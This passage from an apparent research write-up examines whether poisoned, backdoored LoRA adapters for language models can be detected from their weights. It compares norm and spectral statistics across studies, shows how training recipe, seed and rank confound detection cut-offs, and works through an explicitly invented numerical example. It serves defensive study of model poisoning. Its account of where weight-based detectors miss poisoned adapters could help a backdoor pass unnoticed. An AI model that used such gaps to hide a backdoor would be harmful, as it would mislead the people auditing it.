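The standard deviation that separated the two groups ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 in the clean adapters and from 1.062 to 1.119 in the poisoned ones, in units of 0.0001. The gap between these published ranges is about 1%, or about a third of the spread among the clean adapters, although Lelle describes it as roughly ten times that spread. Since the statistic grows in proportion to the whole adapter, scaling up the highest-scoring clean adapter by 1% would make it score as high as the lowest-scoring poisoned one.

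Two more adapters also scored high, though neither had a working backdoor. They were trained with 5 and 10 poisoned examples and scored 1.101 and 1.113, well above the clean range, but responded to the trigger on 0% and 1.7% of test prompts, no more often than a clean adapter. The norms may therefore reflect a few training examples that contradict the rest, whether or not the model learns the trigger. Mislabelled prompts might have a similar effect. One could test this explanation by adding 20 prompts that teach a harmless exception and checking whether the norms rise as much.

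### Size or shape?

The two backdoor studies disagree about which measures separate clean from poisoned adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that top share did better than σ1. Lelle, using a single training recipe, found that norms did better than most measures of shape, and that several measures of how strongly a few directions dominate had an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.64. Lelle concludes that the backdoor raises norms across many matrices rather than concentrating each matrix's spectrum in a few directions.

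That conclusion is a little too strong, because the average entropy of the singular values in the feed-forward matrices was lower in the poisoned adapters, with an AUC of 0.92. Their spectra were somewhat steeper by that measure, even if the top few directions did not stand out.

Unmatched recipes could explain why σ1 did poorly in the first study. If learning rate and training length change the size of clean adapters severalfold, an effect of a few per cent on σ1 will be very hard to detect, while a change in shape might still be detectable. But the studies also used different tasks and triggers, and the first covered only attention matrices, while the largest changes in the second were in feed-forward ones. Recomputing the first study's AUCs using only adapters with matching recipes would show how much the unmatched recipes contributed.

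### The cut-off depends on the model, seed and rank

Lelle repeated the experiment with two other base models, using the same rank and number of steps. The table gives the AUC of four statistics.

| Statistic | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 4 clean and 30 poisoned | Qwen2.5-7B, 4 clean and 19 poisoned | Llama-3.2-1B, 3 clean and 3 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of norms | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Average norm | 0.98 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
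| Average entropy | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Average participation ratio | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The statistic that worked best for the smaller Qwen model did little better than chance for Llama, where the average norm separated the groups perfectly. The Llama result is weak evidence because each group had only three adapters. A statistic unrelated to the poison would separate groups that small perfectly, in one direction or the other, a tenth of the time. With many statistics to choose from, one or two perfect scores would not be surprising.

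On Qwen2.5-7B, the random seed affected the standard deviation of the norms more than the number of poisoned examples did. Changing only the seed altered it by up to 10%, while changing only the number of poisoned examples altered it by at most about 4%. The seed determined A's starting values, the order of the training examples and which examples were poisoned.

Comparing adapters with the same seed removes some of this variation, but comparison remains difficult. The published ranges imply that one adapter trained with seven poisoned examples showed the triggered behaviour at least 58% of the time, yet had a slightly lower standard deviation than the clean adapter with the same seed. Training data can therefore change a model's behaviour substantially without making the adapter larger by this measure.

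Cut-offs also failed when Lelle changed the rank for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The cut-off from rank 16 missed all three poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones at rank 32. Within each rank, the clean and poisoned adapters still separated perfectly.

This failure depends partly on whether the measurement includes γ. Lelle measured BA without it, and the clean adapters scored about 0.8 at rank 8, 1.04 at rank 16 and 1.27 at rank 32, in units of 0.0001. If α stayed at 16, as the description of the experiment implies, γ was 2, 1 and 0.5 at these ranks. Including it changes the scores to about 1.6, 1.04 and 0.63, so the higher-rank adapters have smaller updates. With γ included, the score would measure the change that the adapter makes to the model, but one cut-off still wouldn't work at every rank.

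Lelle warns that the cut-offs for both the weight-based detector and a separate behavioural one come from very few clean adapters. Clean adapters trained with a wider range of optimizer settings and training lengths could score above the current cut-offs. The experiment shows that the data has an effect under one recipe, but it doesn't set a limit for adapters trained with another.

### Recovering the recipe

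A fair comparison starts with whatever is known about the adapter's training. PEFT, a widely used library for training and sharing LoRA adapters, saves a configuration file with the weights. The file records the base model, the rank, α, the types of matrices the adapter changes, and whether γ is α/r or α/√r. This is enough to compute γBA correctly and to choose reference adapters with the same structure.

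An adapter's configuration file doesn't record the learning rate, schedule, number of steps, batch size or optimizer used in training. The person who shared the adapter may have listed these on its web page or uploaded a training log, but the adapter format doesn't require it. Someone may also have changed α or rescaled the weights after training, so the γ in the file isn't necessarily the one used in training.

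PEFT fills A with random numbers from a known range by default, so a much larger A is a rough sign that training moved it a long way. But the training data can also affect how far the weights move. Lelle trained two groups of Qwen2.5-1.5B adapters with the same recipe, and the ratio of B's norm to A's still tended to be higher in the poisoned group, with an AUC of 0.87.

If the learning rate and number of steps are unknown, the adapter can only be compared with ordinary adapters trained using a range of plausible recipes. A σ1 within their range gives no reason to suspect unusual data. A σ1 outside it may still have an innocent explanation, such as a learning rate higher than any used for the reference adapters.

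### Training reference adapters

The reference adapters should use the same base model, rank, α, optimizer, batch size and adapted matrices as the adapter in question. The optimizer matters because Muon and AdamW can produce quite different spectra. The references should be trained on ordinary data that is similar to the adapter's own in task, number of examples and text length. Otherwise, a spectral difference that comes from the task, such as classifying sentences rather than writing code, could be mistaken for a sign of something more specific.

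Varying the learning rate and the number of steps separately allows the effect of each to be estimated. A grid of three learning rates, three training lengths and three seeds takes 27 runs, which is manageable for a small model but expensive for a large one. A few reference datasets may be enough. When Salama and colleagues estimated dataset sizes between 1 and 50 images, references from five image collections gave 86.4% accuracy, and references from just one gave about 80%. Those adapters shared a standard recipe, however, so the result is little evidence of how many recipes a reference set needs.

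Repeating each recipe with several seeds shows how much two adapters differ by chance. Some matrices tend to stand out regardless of the seed. When Xie and Alanwar retrained two adapters with other seeds, the ranking of the matrices by intruder threshold stayed similar, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.93. Comparing each matrix with its counterpart in the reference adapters is therefore more informative than comparing it with an average over the whole adapter.

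Checkpoints from a single long run can't fully replace separate short runs. With a linear schedule, the learning rate at step 750 is half its peak in a 1,500-step run but zero in a 750-step run. The two adapters have trained for the same number of steps, but their schedules and summed learning rates differ. Checkpoints can still show whether a difference persists or appears only briefly.

### An example with invented numbers

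Suppose that ordinary reference adapters for one weight matrix have the following average values of σ1. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Peak learning rate | 500 steps | 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 2.16 |
| 0.0002 | 2.30 | 4.96 |

Doubling the learning rate multiplies σ1 by 2.30, and tripling the number of steps multiplies it by 2.16. Taking logarithms turns these factors into exponents:

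ln 2.30 / ln 2 ≈ 1.2 and ln 2.16 / ln 3 ≈ 0.7

so that, within this grid, σ1 is proportional to η^1.2 · T^0.7, where η is the peak learning rate and T is the number of steps.

Now compare two adapters whose training data is unknown. The first trained for 500 steps at 0.0001, and the second for 1,500 steps at 0.0002. Without the references, a σ1 that is 4.9 times larger in the second adapter might suggest that it learned something much stronger. But the recipes alone predict a ratio of

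2^1.2 × 3^0.7 ≈ 4.96

The observed ratio is about 1% lower, so no difference in size is left for the data to explain.

The precision of this conclusion depends on how much σ1 varies between seeds. If it typically varies by 5% between runs with the same recipe, the ratio between two adapters' σ1 values varies by about 7%. An observed ratio of 6.5 would be 31% higher than predicted, nearly four times the typical variation, and would need another explanation. It would take about 22 pairs to detect a 3% effect like the one on the feed-forward norms in Lelle's adapters.

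The exponents are uncertain too. If the learning-rate exponent were 1.3, the predicted ratio would be 5.31, about 7% higher. The exponents can also vary across the grid, since growth can go from roughly linear to quadratic as A starts to change. It is therefore safer to train references with each adapter's exact recipe, when it is known, and use the formula only to fill small gaps between recipes.

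The adapters could still differ in shape. Suppose reference adapters trained with the second recipe have an average top share of 0.40, with a typical variation of 0.03, and the second adapter has a top share of 0.55. Its size is normal for its recipe, but its spectrum is unusually steep. A small error in γ or in the learning-rate exponent can't explain this difference. The data or an unrecorded difference in training, such as another optimizer, might explain it.

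The comparison should therefore report σ1 and a measure of shape separately. A single score for how unusual the adapter is would hide the fact that only the shape needs explaining in this example.

### Matching adapters by σ1 or by loss

When an adapter's training recipe is unknown, comparing the adapter with reference adapters that have the same σ1 can be useful for studying shape or direction, because it removes the difference in size. But it also removes any effect the data had on size.

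In the same invented example, suppose some unusual data raises σ1 by 30% at every learning rate. An adapter trained on it for 500 steps at 0.0001 would have a σ1 of 1.30. An ordinary adapter would reach the same value at a learning rate about 24% higher, since 1.24^1.2 is about 1.30. Matching the two by σ1 would hide the 30% effect. It could also create a misleading difference in shape, because the ordinary adapter had a higher learning rate.

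Matching by training loss has a similar problem. Data with a simple, consistent pattern may produce gradients that agree more often, so the adapter grows faster and its loss falls faster. Suppose that such an adapter has a σ1 43% larger than an ordinary one's after 500 steps, and that it reaches the ordinary adapter's final loss after only 300 steps. If its σ1 grows in proportion to T^0.7, it is about 30% smaller at step 300 than at step 500. Since 1.43 × 0.70 is about 1, the two adapters would have about the same σ1 at equal loss.

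Two adapters with equal loss may not have learned their tasks equally well. One-word labels are usually easier to predict than written explanations, and a dataset with many repeated answers allows a lower loss than a varied one. Stopping both runs at a loss of 0.5 could therefore end one early and bring the other close to the lowest loss it can reach.

Matching adapters by recipe avoids choosing the references by something that the data affects. It measures the full effect of changing the data under that recipe, including any effect on the speed of learning. Matching by σ1 then tests the narrower question of whether adapters of the same size still differ in shape or direction. If an effect appears only when matching by recipe, the data may have changed mainly how fast the adapter grew. An effect on shape that appears in both comparisons, over several seeds and checkpoints, is harder to attribute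 to more intense training.
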